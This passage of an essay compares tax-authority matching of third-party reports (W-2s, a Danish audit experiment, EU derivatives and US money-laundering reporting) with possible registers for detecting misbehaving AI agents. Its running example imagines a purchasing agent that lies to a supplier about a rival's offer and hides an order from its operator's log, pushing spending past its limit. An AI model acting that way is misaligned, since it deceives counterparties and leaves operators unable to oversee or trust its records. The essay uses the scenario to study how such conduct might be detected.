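# Third-Party Reporting in Taxation and the Detection of Misbehaving AI Agents

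## Tax reports, AI agents and the question that links them

Third-party reporting requires someone other than the taxpayer, such as an employer or a bank, to tell the tax authority what the taxpayer received. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues observed in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2010) that all advanced economies use it extensively. People declare nearly all of the income that is reported this way, but leave out a good deal of the income that is not.

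An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world, such as buying, writing code or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. Agents now deal with people and firms that neither own nor control them but see part of what they do. It is an open question whether reports from these people and firms could expose an agent's misconduct in the way that an employer's report exposes an undeclared wage. Taxation is the easier place to start because it already has working reporting systems.

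### A clerk and a plumber

In the United States, a salaried hospital clerk and a self-employed plumber whom householders pay in cash might each earn $60,000 a year.

The hospital deducts income tax from the clerk's wages before paying her, which is called withholding. After the year ends, it reports her wages and the tax it withheld on Form W-2. This is an information return, a form on which a third party reports a payment to the tax authority, with a copy to the taxpayer. For wages paid in 2025, the IRS (the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority) required employers to file the form with the Social Security Administration and give employees their copies by February 2, 2026. Most individual tax returns are due in mid-April, so the government has the clerk's figures about ten weeks before the deadline, and she has a copy of them.

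The plumber's customers don't report what they pay him, because only people who pay in the course of a trade or business have to file. The IRS's *Instructions for Forms 1099-MISC and 1099-NEC* state, "Personal payments are not reportable." The IRS therefore knows nothing about his jobs for householders until he files his return. A restaurant that pays him $2,000 or more during 2026 must report the payments, but one that hires him only for a single $1,500 job does not have to. If customers pay by card, the company that settles the payments has its own form to file.

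In 2021 the Biden administration proposed another way to detect income of this kind. Banks would have had to report the total flows into and out of any account above $600, a threshold the administration later raised to $10,000. These reports would not have shown cash that the plumber spent without depositing it. *The Tax Information Gap at the Top* (Blank and Glogower, 2023) describes how legislators, taxpayers and banks resisted the plan, which never reached the legislation that Congress considered.

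### What happens after they file

In the spring, the clerk and the plumber each file a tax return. This is self-reporting, which means disclosure by the party whose conduct is in question. For the clerk, it is mostly copying. The IRS first learns of the plumber's income from his return, and he decides what goes in it.

The next step is matching, which compares two separately made records of the same event to find differences. According to the IRS's *Topic no. 652, Notice of underreported income*, an automated system compares each return with the information returns that third parties filed. If the figures seem to disagree, an examiner reviews the case, and if the examiner confirms the discrepancy, the IRS sends the taxpayer a CP2000 notice. The notice shows the two amounts side by side, names the payer and proposes a correction. It is not a bill, and the IRS (2019) has explained that it is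 not formal notice of an audit either. A taxpayer who thinks the payer made a mistake can reply with evidence.

An audit is much more involved than matching, with the IRS examining the return and the records behind it by mail or in person. According to *Compliance presence*, a chapter of the IRS's annual data book, the agency closed 497,621 audits and 987,460 matching cases in fiscal year 2025. It processed 271.4 million returns and other forms that year, or roughly 545 for every audit. The IRS (2025) counted almost 4.6 billion information returns, the raw material for matching, in fiscal year 2024. Audits still accounted for most of the extra tax, with an average of about $54,000 recommended per audit and about $6,000 assessed per matching case. Matching takes less work per case and can cover more taxpayers, but it requires somebody else to have filed a form.

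For that reason the audit rate is a poor guide to anyone's chance of getting caught. Kleven and colleagues, who analysed a randomised audit experiment in Denmark, make this point with an argument from the economist Joel Slemrod. If the clerk leaves out half her wages, a computer will find the gap whether or not anyone audits her. The plumber can be caught leaving out half his takings only if an auditor picks him, and even then the auditor may miss the hidden income.

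The American figures fit this picture. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) puts misreporting at 55% of income that is subject to little or no information reporting, 6% where there is substantial reporting, and 1% where there is withholding as well. The 1% rate for wages therefore reflects both withholding and reporting, so a comparison with AI shouldn't credit it to reporting alone. The percentages come from tax years 2014 to 2016, and the IRS has published nothing newer. Its former data chief, Barry Johnson, complains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that a 2025 update is late.

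### A purchasing agent and a supplier

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe agents as systems that take a general instruction, form a plan and carry it out, making transactions along the way. For example, a hotel might give an agent a budget and tell it to buy 400 sets of bed linen by Friday. The agent finds suppliers, writes to them, negotiates the price, places an order and pays.

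The hotel is the operator, the person or organisation that runs an agent and answers for it. The developer is the company that trained the model behind the agent. The linen supplier is a counterparty, which here means any person, firm or agent on the other side of an agent's action. The term includes those who never agreed to anything, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle, an example from *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for agents.

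Suppose that the agent, to get a better price, falsely tells the supplier that a rival has offered the linen at $35 a set. The supplier lowers its price from $41 to $36 and the sale goes through. Three parties hold some record of this.

The hotel has the fullest record, if it kept one. Its logs can show every message the agent sent, every tool it used and every page it read, and they can show that there was no $35 offer. But the logs belong to the hotel, which gained from the lie. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a typical operator-side tool, a program that checks an agent's actions before they run and writes the blocked ones to a local file. The owner can switch the program off, and the agent's counterparties get no record that they can check.

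The model's developer may have a record too. If the hotel uses the model through the developer's servers, the developer can scan the traffic for signs of misuse, but it will not know whether any linen arrived. If the hotel downloaded the model and runs it on its own machines, the developer may have no record.

The supplier has the messages it received, the order, the invoice and the payment. These records are interesting because the supplier made them for its own purposes and the hotel cannot edit them. They are also narrow, since the supplier can tell from them that the agent mentioned an offer of $35 but not that the offer was invented.

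The supplier could file a routine record or make an accusation. A routine record is a report made of every dealing of a given kind, whether or not anything looks wrong. A W-2 is one example, and the hospital needs no opinion about the clerk's honesty to file it. An accusation is a report made only when the reporter believes that something wrong was done. The supplier doesn't believe that, so it would not make one. Either kind of report would need a register, which is the body or system that receives reports and matches them.

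The parts line up as follows.

| In taxation | With AI agents | An early difference |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer | Agent, or its operator | A taxpayer is one legal person; an agent and its operator are two separate things, and only the operator can pay a fine |
| Employer or bank | Counterparty | An employer knows whom it pays; a counterparty may meet an agent once and not know it is an agent |
| Tax return | Operator's log | The taxpayer must file a return; the operator keeps its log to itself |
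| Information return | Counterparty's report | A W-2 has fixed boxes; nobody has settled what a report on an agent would contain |
| Tax authority | Register | The tax authority exists |

### Four conditions

The clerk's W-2 works because of some ordinary facts about hospitals and payrolls. When the report concerns an AI agent, we have to ask whether each of those facts has an equivalent.

1. Does the reporter see the event? The hospital pays the wage, so it can hardly miss it. A supplier sees only what the agent sends to it. It sees nothing of the agent's other dealings, and nothing that passes through a side channel, a route of communication or action that the reporting system does not record. It may not even know that it is dealing with software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, found that most agents do not disclose to third parties by default that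 they are AI.

2. Does the reporter have a stake in hiding it? The hospital has a reason to report wages, since it deducts them from its own taxable income if it is run for profit and has little to gain from hiding them if it is not. A householder who gets a discount for cash has a reason to keep quiet. Some of an agent's counterparties will resemble the householder. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that not all of them want to verify whom they are dealing with, because checks cost money, slow things down and drive away agents that would rather stay anonymous. At the far end lies collusion, an agreement, open or tacit, between the reported party and the reporter to withhold or falsify a report. There is also displacement, the movement of misconduct from reported to unreported dealings when reporting begins. A plumber with something to hide prefers householders to restaurants.

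3. Can the reporter name the party? Every W-2 carries the employee's Social Security number. US rules take the number so seriously that a business paying a lawyer who will not supply one must withhold tax from the payment. For agents the equivalent task is attribution, establishing which agent, and which operator, an observed action came from. Hadfield and Koh wrote in September 2025 that identity and registration systems for agents were missing, and one remedy they consider is to tie every agent that makes a contract to a person or firm that answers for it. The European Union's AI register does not do this job. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, it records that a system exists and who provides it, does not link the record to what the system does in use, and probably leaves out most agents. A name must also last. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an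 agent with a bad history can otherwise come back under a fresh identity.

4. Does the reporter report something checkable? A wage is a number, and two numbers either agree or they don't. Much of what an agent might do wrong has no such number. Suppose the supplier files a routine record of the linen sale: 400 sets, $36 each, paid on Thursday. The hotel's log will agree with it to the cent, and the lie will stay where it was. To find it, the supplier's report would have to include what the agent said about the rival, and someone would have to compare that with the rival's own records.

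The fourth condition looks the hardest to meet. The first three are partly matters of law and engineering, and someone could in principle build the missing pieces. It is less clear that misconduct in general can be reduced to entries that a machine can compare, although some kinds surely can, such as an order that the agent placed but that is missing from its log.

### No working example yet

The comparison between taxpayers and agents is an analogy. The record on wages is a good reason to consider a similar arrangement for agents, but it is not evidence that the arrangement would work for them. No one has tested such a scheme for agents at scale.

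The closest thing in operation to third-party reporting on AI agents is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries of agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company runs. It went live in January 2026. An agent gets an entry in an identity registry, and its clients can then post scores to a reputation registry, with a label for what they are scoring. The software stops an agent's owner from rating it. Clients can attach proof of payment but don't have to. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents and more than 150,000 pieces of feedback on three blockchains up to mid-May.

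Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% of these agents had a valid registration file and at least one working address. More than 98% of the feedback had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task, according to *AgentValve* (2026), which draws on the same study. Xiong and colleagues also flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as probable sock puppets, meaning coordinated accounts posing as independent reviewers. Faking a reputation cost a few cents at most. On the Base blockchain, 87% of the rated agents had no valid feedback left after the suspected sock puppets were removed.

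ERC-8004 leaves out most of what makes the tax model work, so this should not count as a failed trial of that model. Nobody has a duty to report, a score is an opinion and not an amount, and there is no second record to match it against. ERC-8004 is closer to a restaurant review site. It does show that voluntary reports are of little use when they are very easy to invent.

Other efforts are smaller or have a different purpose. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 336 records of agent failures, compiled from public reports, and its compilers caution against reading them as rates of failure in deployment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) consulted 23 experts and produced a preliminary list of what a report on a security incident involving an agent should contain. The closest experiment, by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, tested reports and shared records among agents in a simulated town.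 None of these efforts requires third parties to report what they know.

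## Why reports from employers and banks keep tax evasion low

For decades, economists could explain why people evade taxes better than why they pay them. The standard model dates from 1972, when Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Gary Becker's economic theory of crime to tax evasion. In their model, a taxpayer knows her true income and decides how much of it to declare. She pays no tax on the income she hides unless an auditor finds it, in which case she pays the tax plus a penalty. When audits are rare and penalties mild, hiding income is very profitable on average, so the model predicts that people will hide a lot of it.

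Audits are rare, and penalties are mild. Kleven and colleagues report that Denmark audits 4.2% of individual taxpayers, counting narrow audits as well as thorough ones. Fines are also rare, because inspectors struggle to tell deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. The American audit rate is lower, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that it fell at every income level between tax years 2010 and 2019. Yet the IRS projects that Americans paid about 85% of the tax they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time. Enforcement and late payments raise the share only to 86.9%.

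In a 1998 survey of the field, James Andreoni, Brian Erard and Jonathan Feinstein wrote that the model "greatly over-predicts noncompliance". In laboratory experiments, volunteers (mostly students) receive an income, decide what to report and risk an audit. When the experimenters set audit rates and penalties at realistic levels, the threat had little effect, and the volunteers cheated more than real taxpayers seem to.

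One popular response was that people must be honest for reasons the model leaves out, such as guilt, patriotism or social norms, which economists call tax morale. Kleven and colleagues suggested instead that the model might be roughly right, but that economists had been using the wrong probability of detection.

### The expected cost of hiding a dollar

Their version of the model needs three quantities.

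- p, the detection probability, is the chance that the tax authority finds the hidden income. For income that only the taxpayer knows about, it is lower than the chance of an audit, because an auditor may look and find nothing.
- θ, the penalty rate, is the penalty as a share of the evaded tax. If θ is 0.5, someone caught hiding $100 of tax pays $150.
- ε, the elasticity of detection, measures how fast p rises with the amount hidden. If ε is 2, hiding 1% more income raises p by 2%.

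Suppose first that the probability of detection, p, stays the same however much the taxpayer hides, so that ε is zero. Hiding a dollar of tax saves her a dollar. With θ at 0.5, she pays $1.50 if the authority finds it, so the expected cost is $1.50 times p. That is 6 cents at p = 0.04, which is close to the Danish audit rate, and $1.43 at p = 0.95. She breaks even at p = 2/3, far above any realistic audit rate. A taxpayer who cares only about money and faces a 4% risk of detection should therefore declare nothing.

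Now let p depend on the amount of income she hides, e. If the tax rate is τ, hiding e saves τe in tax and carries an expected cost of p(1 + θ)τe. Her expected gain is

τe − p(1 + θ)τe

She goes on hiding income until another dollar adds nothing to this gain, which happens where its derivative with respect to e is zero. After dividing by τ, we get

1 − (1 + θ)(p + e × dp/de) = 0

By definition ε = (dp/de) × (e/p), so the last bracket equals p(1 + ε), and the condition becomes

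p(1 + θ)(1 + ε) = 1

The 1 on the right is the dollar of tax that she saves, and the left side is the expected cost of hiding it. Most of that cost comes from the term with ε, because hiding another dollar makes detection more likely for all the dollars she has already hidden. With p at 0.04 and θ at 0.5, the condition holds when ε is about 15.7, meaning that hiding 1% more raises the chance of detection by almost 16%. A large enough ε can stop her from hiding more even if there is no penalty, because she may not want to risk losing what she has already saved.

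The tax rate drops out of the condition because, in this version of the model, a higher rate raises the reward for hiding a dollar and the cost of getting caught in the same proportion. This result assumes that the penalty is proportional to the evaded tax and that the taxpayer is indifferent to risk. The assumption about risk makes low evasion harder to explain, since people who dislike risk would evade less.

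### Where the chance of detection drops

An elasticity near 16 sounds far-fetched. Third-party reporting can produce one, though only around a particular level of declared income.

Suppose a nurse earns $57,000 in wages, which her hospital reports to the tax authority, and $3,000 in cash for looking after a neighbour's mother, which nobody reports. If she declares only part of her income, she will declare the wages first, because the tax authority can find missing wages by comparing her return with the hospital's report but has almost no evidence of the cash.

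If she hides only the cash, p might be 0.04. She saves $900 in tax at an expected cost of $54, which leaves her $846 ahead. Suppose she also leaves out $1,000 of her wages. Matching raises p to perhaps 0.95. In the model, detection uncovers everything or nothing, so the cash is now as likely to be found as the wages. She saves $1,200 in tax at an expected cost of $1,710, which leaves her $510 behind.

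In reality, a notice about missing wages might not lead anyone to the cash. Her decision would still be the same, because hiding the $1,000 of wages alone saves $300 and has an expected cost of about $428.

So p is close to 1 as long as she declares less than $57,000, and it falls steeply towards zero once she declares more, because the authority has no record of her remaining income and too few auditors to search for it without one. She will declare just over $57,000, which is nearly all her income. At that point, the chance of detection is low and ε is very high. The audit rate alone would not explain her honesty.

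This reasoning assumes that the hospital and the nurse don't collude. A companion model by Kleven, Kreiner and Saez suggests that this assumption is safer for large firms with proper books than for small ones. The reasoning also assumes that the nurse knows what the hospital reported. This is easy to overlook in taxation, where she receives a copy of the form, but it matters for AI agents. A hotel can steer its purchasing agent away from a detectable lie only if the hotel knows which dealings the supplier will report. An unexpected report might expose the lie afterwards, but it would not have prevented it.

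The model yields predictions that a tax authority can test. Evasion should be close to zero on income that third parties report and high on other income. Audits and threats of audits should change how much of this other income people declare, but have almost no effect on how much they declare of the income that third parties report.

### An experiment on 42,784 Danish taxpayers

The Danish tax authority, SKAT, ran the test with Kleven and colleagues in 2007 and 2008. It drew a random sample of 25,020 employees (including pensioners and the unemployed) and 17,764 self-employed people, oversampling complicated returns. The economists then reweighted the evasion figures to represent all Danish taxpayers.

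By the end of January, employers, banks and other third parties have sent most of their reports to SKAT, the Danish tax agency. In mid-March, SKAT sends each taxpayer a return with those figures filled in. The taxpayer can change the return until May 1, and if she does nothing, it becomes final.

In the first stage, SKAT randomly chose half of the people in the sample and audited their tax returns for 2006, without warning them or telling them that they were in a study. Its inspectors attended training workshops, worked from detailed manuals and examined every item on each return. The audits took 21% of SKAT's audit resources for the year. Inspectors audited 98.7% of the selected employees and 92% of the selected self-employed people. The rest had died, left the country or could not be reached. SKAT did not audit the other half of the sample, even when its computers flagged a return that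 it would normally have audited.

For each item, the economists knew what the third party reported, what the taxpayer declared and what the auditor concluded. Suppose an employer reported 100,000 kroner, the taxpayer declared 80,000, and the auditor found the correct amount to be 130,000. The economists would count 20,000 of the 50,000 shortfall as evasion of third-party-reported income, because the taxpayer declared that much less than the employer reported. They would count the other 30,000 as evasion of self-reported income.

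Overall, the auditors found evasion worth 1.8% of net income, or about $750 a person. Third parties had reported 95% of all income, and people evaded tax on only 0.3% of that. They evaded tax on 37% of the remaining income, which accounted for 87% of all the evasion the auditors found.

| Evasion found by Danish auditors | Third-party-reported | Self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | 0.3% | 37% |
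| Positive income only | 0.2% | 15.8% |
| Self-employment income | 0.9% | 11.6% |

These percentages come from the 2010 working paper. In the abstract of the 2011 version, published in *Econometrica*, Kleven and colleagues describe the two rates only as "close to zero" and "substantial".

The 37% evasion rate looks very large because it is calculated as a share of a small amount. Self-reported net income is what remains after people subtract losses and deductions from their gains, and in Denmark the two nearly cancel out. If we count only positive income, the rate is 15.8%, so as far as the auditors could tell, Danes declared about 84% of the positive income that nobody else had reported.

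### What audits and threats changed

Kleven and colleagues found that the people SKAT had audited increased their declared net income the following year by 2,554 kroner (about $500) more than those it had not audited. This extra increase equaled 45% of what the audits had uncovered, and 91% of it was self-reported income. The effect on third-party-reported income was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

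The model predicts this if people learn from an audit that detection is more likely than they had thought. They had little to learn about wages, where detection was already close to certain. SKAT's methods probably led them to overestimate the chance of detection, since it usually contacts people only when an inspector thinks he has found something. A taxpayer whose audit found nothing might never hear of it.

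In the second stage, SKAT randomly assigned employees from both halves of the sample to three equal groups. In the spring of 2008, about a month before the filing deadline, it told one group by letter that it would certainly audit their next return, and told another that it would audit half of the people in their group. The third group got no letter. SKAT could not include the self-employed in this stage, which is a limitation because they had the most income to hide.

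Among people who got no letter, 13.4% changed the return that SKAT had filled in for them. A letter raised that by 1.65 percentage points, or about an eighth. Almost all of the additional changes increased taxable income. The letter threatening a certain audit had about twice the effect of the one threatening a 50% chance of an audit. The effects were concentrated among people whom SKAT had not audited the year before, presumably because the earlier audit had already scared the others.

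An increase of 1.65 points is small for a threat of certain audit. One reason is that employees have little self-reported income to correct. Another is that even a certain audit may miss evasion, because the inspector has no record of cash that nobody reported. The letters also drew complaints from people who resented the attention. Kleven and colleagues suspect that these people were honest, since tax evaders would be unlikely to draw attention to themselves by writing to the tax authority.

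High tax rates may also cause evasion, and the economists used the Danish data to check. At 318,700 kroner, the marginal tax rate on self-employment income jumped from 49% to 62%. Almost five times as many self-employed people declared an income right around that threshold as in the neighbouring income bands. The audits removed some of this crowding, so part of it came from hiding income. Most of it remained, which looked like legal avoidance or a real decision to earn less. Kleven and colleagues attribute roughly a third of the response to evasion, though their method counts any evasion that auditors missed as avoidance. The tax rate affected evasion somewhat, but much less than whether a third party had reported the income.

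### The American rates

The IRS sorts income into four groups by what it calls visibility. People misreport 1% of income with reporting and withholding, 6% of income with reporting alone, between 6% and 55% of income with some reporting, and 55% of income with little or no reporting. The least visible group, which includes sole proprietors' profits, farm income, rents and royalties, accounts for $179 billion of the tax gap projected for 2022, about a quarter of the total. The IRS publishes 55% as the share of this income that people misreport, although Blank and Glogower give it as the share reported properly.

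The American figure of 55% is far higher than the Danish 15.8% partly because the IRS adds an estimate of the evasion its auditors missed, while the Danish figures include no such estimate. An older American audit programme multiplied the evasion its auditors found by 3.28, a factor based on a 1976 survey of taxpayers that Kleven and colleagues regard as very noisy. Applying that factor to Denmark would raise the estimated evasion rate for self-reported positive income to roughly 40% to 50%, but the rate for third-party-reported income would still be below 1%.

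Whether people declare most of the income that only they know about depends on how much evasion auditors miss. Danish auditors found that people declared most of it, while the IRS's estimate implies that Americans declare a bit less than half. Even American sole proprietors declare a good deal of income that they could probably have hidden.

The US figures have a further weakness. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that the agency carries the rates from 2014 to 2016 forward on the assumption that behaviour has not changed. Because of that assumption, the later projections cannot be used to test the Danish model. The model predicts that when audit rates fall, as they did during the 2010s, misreporting rises for income like the plumber's but not for wages.

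### How much of the difference is due to reporting?

SKAT randomly assigned the audits and the letters but not third-party reporting, so the gap between 0.3% and 37% is a correlation, as Kleven and colleagues acknowledge. Wages differ from a plumber's takings in several other ways that might explain part of the gap.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that different people earn the two kinds of income. Perhaps people who want to cheat choose self-employment, or perhaps running a business makes people more willing to cheat. But some self-employed people also have income that third parties report, such as a contractor's fee from a firm. The self-employed evaded only 0.9% on that income, compared with 11.6% on the self-employment income that they alone reported. If they were simply more willing to cheat, they would have evaded heavily on both. The comparison isn't conclusive, because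 a contract with a firm differs from a cash job for a householder in other ways besides reporting, but the gap is hard to explain unless reporting plays a large role.

The effect of withholding is harder to separate from that of reporting. An employee whose employer has already sent her tax to the government gains less by leaving out her wages, and she may have to claim a refund to gain anything. Kleven and colleagues found that evasion of third-party-reported income was 0.2% with withholding and 2.1% without it. The corresponding American rates are 1% and 6%. Withholding seems to help, but most of the gap in evasion rates between third-party-reported and self-reported income remains without it. The 2.1% and 6% rates are therefore the appropriate tax benchmarks for a scheme that only collects reports on AI agents.

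Denmark's prefilled tax returns may also have contributed to its low evasion. A Dane who does nothing ends up with a return that matches the third-party reports, and she has to enter a false number to understate her wages. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from convenience rather than fear of being caught. The American figures suggest that convenience isn't the whole explanation, since workers in the United States normally have to enter their own wages and still get them right 99% of the time.

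The evasion that auditors miss is bound to be concentrated in self-reported income, where there is little to trace, so correcting for it would widen the gap in evasion between income that third parties report and income they don't. The IRS tries to correct for it, but its method leaves out illegal activities and covers digital assets poorly, and the agency warns that small samples of very rich taxpayers may miss a few enormous cases. Neither country's figures can show how much income people had moved, before the audits, into forms that third parties don't report.

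The economists' definition of evasion matters more for AI agents. In the Danish study, people count as evading tax on third-party-reported income only if they declare less than the third party reported. If an employer reports 100,000 kroner and pays another 30,000 in unreported cash, the cash counts as self-reported income. The 0.3% therefore measures how rarely people contradict an existing report, not how complete the reports are. Such a measure would miss the lie in the linen sale in the same way.

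### Tax morale

The rival explanation is that people pay because they think they should. Kleven and colleagues tested it by trying to predict which audited taxpayers had made errors that auditors corrected. Women and church members were somewhat less likely to need a correction, and married people somewhat more likely. But these and other social and economic characteristics, including age, home ownership and industry, explained only about 2% of the variation. Facts from the tax return, chiefly whether someone had self-reported income and how much, explained about 17%. Adding the social and economic characteristics to the facts from the return barely improved the prediction.

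This comparison is somewhat biased against tax morale as an explanation. Church membership is a crude measure of how guilty someone would feel about cheating the state. People with no self-reported income also have little opportunity to evade, so the tax-return variables were bound to predict evasion well. More than 80% of the variation remained unexplained, and moral scruples could account for some of it.

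An American experiment tested morale more directly. Marsha Blumenthal, Charles Christian and Joel Slemrod reported in 2001 that appeals to social norms and fairness had no effect on what taxpayers declared. The Danish letters, which threatened audits, did have an effect. The appeals may have failed only because a letter from a tax authority can't strengthen people's conscience, not because they lack one.

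The self-employed Danes are stronger evidence against morale as the main explanation. As a group, they declared nearly all of the income that third parties reported and noticeably less of the rest. Someone who pays tax out of duty ought to feel as obliged to declare cash from a householder as a fee from a firm.

Similarly, training an AI agent not to lie is meant to make it unwilling to cheat, while a register of reports from its counterparties would be meant to keep it from cheating unnoticed. The Danish results support relying on reports when they are complete and easy to check, as wage reports are. But they don't show how well training works on AI agents, and a developer can change an agent's dispositions far more directly than a government can change a taxpayer's.

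Morale could play a larger part in why people declare income that nobody else reports. A plumber who faced a flat 4% chance of detection and cared only about money would hide all his cash takings, but Danish auditors found people hiding about a sixth of their positive self-reported income. Part of the difference must be evasion that the auditors missed, and part must be that a plumber who claimed to have earned nothing all year would attract suspicion. Kleven and colleagues accept that morale may explain some of the rest, but their experiment could not measure how much.

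## What a counterparty would report, and to whom

A routine record such as the clerk's W-2 is made before anyone suspects a problem, and suspicion arises only if matching later turns up a discrepancy. Most reporting about AI consists of accusations, which people write after deciding that a system did something wrong.

The two kinds of report also differ in what we can infer when nobody files one. If the hospital files no W-2, the missing form is a clue, and the IRS can penalise the hospital without proving anything about the clerk. If nobody accuses an agent, it may have behaved well, or its victims may have failed to notice or decided that a complaint wasn't worth the time.

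### One purchase, two kinds of report

Suppose the hotel lets its purchasing agent spend up to $15,000 on bed linen. On Thursday the agent orders 400 sets at $36 each. On Friday it orders another 60 at the same price, but this order never appears in the hotel's log. If the supplier had to file a routine record of every sale to an agent, and the hotel had to file one of every purchase, the register would hold the following.

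| Field | Thursday's order | Friday's order |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Hotel's agent; linen supplier | Hotel's agent; linen supplier |
| Time | 14:05 | 09:40 |
| Action | Order for 400 sets | Order for 60 sets |
| Amount | $14,400 | $2,160 |
| Permission relied on | Linen, up to $15,000 | Linen, up to $15,000 |
| Hotel's matching entry | Agrees in every field | None |

The permission field has no equivalent on a W-2. It resembles part of the shared record that Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested, in which every entry includes a signature and the permission that allowed it. The field is useful here because each order is within the limit, but the two together come to $16,560.

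The register shows that Friday's order has no matching record, but not why. The agent may have left it out of the log, someone at the hotel may have deleted it, or the supplier may have invented a sale. The sensible next step is to send both sides a query, much like the IRS's CP2000 notice. If the agent hid the order from the hotel too, the hotel would find out from its copy of the supplier's record.

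The agent's lie about a rival's $35 offer does not appear in this table. The supplier's sales manager might discover it weeks later, if she learns from the rival at a trade fair that it never quoted a price. She could then make an accusation, but somebody would have to investigate it, because the register holds nothing to compare it with. She would have had no reason to complain about Friday's order, because the hotel paid for it in full. A register that took only accusations, or only the kind of report shown in the table, would miss one of the two problems.

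Who should run the register depends on where the agents meet. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes agents that all belong to one organisation, agents of several organisations that share a set of rules, and agents on the open internet. A single organisation already has the records from both sides of every dealing. A marketplace could collect records from the firms that trade on it, though it may favour some firms over others. In one of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulations, a dishonest host upheld none of 42 complaints against its own agents. No existing body is responsible for collecting records on the open internet, so a government or a group of firms would have to create one.

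### Derivatives traders already report both sides

The European Union has run registers of this kind since 2014. They cover derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. When two banks agree on one, the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) requires each of them to report it by the end of the next business day. If a bank makes a private deal with a company outside finance that trades few derivatives, the bank has to report for both. The reports go to trade repositories, companies that collect them for the authorities. A repository first pairs the two reports that describe the same trade, then checks whether their contents match.

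Pairing and matching have both proved difficult. FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* gives the first official matching rate, 40%, which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) released only after a freedom of information request. A-Team Insight reports that about 47% of open derivatives were still unpaired in early 2021. The EU introduced a stricter common format in 2024, and ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) shows the share of unpaired reports falling from about 30% in mid-2024 to between 10% and 12% at the end of 2025. The report's chapter on derivatives gives no matching rate to compare with the earlier 40%. For securities lending and similar deals, which both sides also report, ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data webinar* (2026) describes the rates of mismatched loan and collateral details as consistently high,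 though slowly falling.

These reporters are mostly companies with a legal duty to report, a standard form, and standard codes for firms and products. After almost twelve years, roughly one report in ten still had no matching report, and there is little reason to think many of these gaps hide misconduct. A register for agents would face the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose it covers a million dealings a day, errors leave 10% of them unpaired, and agents hide one order in a thousand. The 1,000 hidden orders would sit among about 100,000 innocent mismatches, so an investigator who picked a mismatch at random would find misconduct about 1% of the time. The IRS has an easier task because it compares yearly totals, which leaves fewer entries where errors can occur.

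A mismatch also doesn't show who made the mistake. ESMA notes that when two firms report different numbers of trades with each other, nobody can tell in advance which one made the error, and the authorities may have to contact both. In its latest exercise, ESMA asked 18 national authorities to contact 86 firms about 228 problems. A year later, 149 had shrunk by at least half. Penalties played a small part, since authorities across the EU imposed only two sanctions or similar measures for bad derivatives reporting in 2024, including a single fine of €90,000.

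The firms would like to report less. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) names reporting by both sides as one of the three largest costs in EU transaction reporting, and as the largest for companies outside finance. Most of that cost comes from reconciling the two reports. The EU's three main reporting regimes together cost firms between €1 billion and €4.2 billion a year. The range is so wide because ESMA extrapolated from a small survey in three different ways.

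ESMA nevertheless rejected a full move to one-sided reports, because the authorities would lose the independent data they use to check whether reports are consistent and complete. It proposed instead that a bank should report for both sides whenever it trades with a company outside finance, however many derivatives the company trades. It also proposed that repositories should stop reconciling the two sides' reports where one side files both. Companies outside finance make up about 55% of those with a duty to report but account for less than 10% of reported trades.

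This compromise is hard to square with ESMA's reason for rejecting one-sided reports. If the bank fills in both halves, they will agree whether or not they are right. ESMA would still require the company to give the bank any details the bank can't know, and the two would still have to reconcile their portfolios to manage risk. Those safeguards help against honest mistakes but do much less against a bank that wants to mislead the authorities. A register for agents should therefore not let the hotel file the supplier's record, even to save the supplier trouble. It could instead follow the tax model, in which one outside report is enough because the taxpayer must also file.

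### Banks that report suspicions

American law against money laundering uses both kinds of report. A bank must file a routine record, called a currency transaction report, when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. It must also file an accusation, called a suspicious activity report, when it suspects a crime. Both go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports.

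Investigators never look at most of the cash reports. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), banks and other businesses filed about 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of these through FinCEN's portal. Some agencies also search copies on their own systems. Counting those copies, agencies opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023. Homeland Security officials told GAO that the reports mostly show lawful activity and are typically used to support a suspicious activity report.

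The cash reports are routine records, like a W-2, but FinCEN has nothing to compare them with because customers don't file a list of their cash deposits. The reports are stored in a database until someone searches for a name. The same would happen to suppliers' reports if suppliers had to report sales made to agents but operators didn't have to file a matching record.

The share of suspicious activity reports that anyone uses is harder to establish. FinCEN states that 11.7% of the investigations the IRS's criminal division opened in 2025 began with a filing, usually a suspicious activity report, but this figure doesn't show what share of reports led to investigations. The Cato Institute (2026), which is critical of the system, estimates that there were 2,631 investigations that year, so about 300 would have started from a filing. Banks and others filed 28.7 million reports of all kinds in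 the same year. Subjects of investigation in five of the FBI's programmes appeared in 20,132 suspicious activity reports, about 0.4% of those filed that year.

These figures understate the reports' value, since 464 agencies can search the database, and 88.6% of the cases that the IRS's criminal division opened in 2025 had at least one filing about the main subject. Investigators seem to use the reports more to look up people they already suspect than to find new suspects. An archive of agents' dealings could be useful in the same way, but only after something else had drawn attention to a particular agent.

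### Why fines for silence produce useless reports

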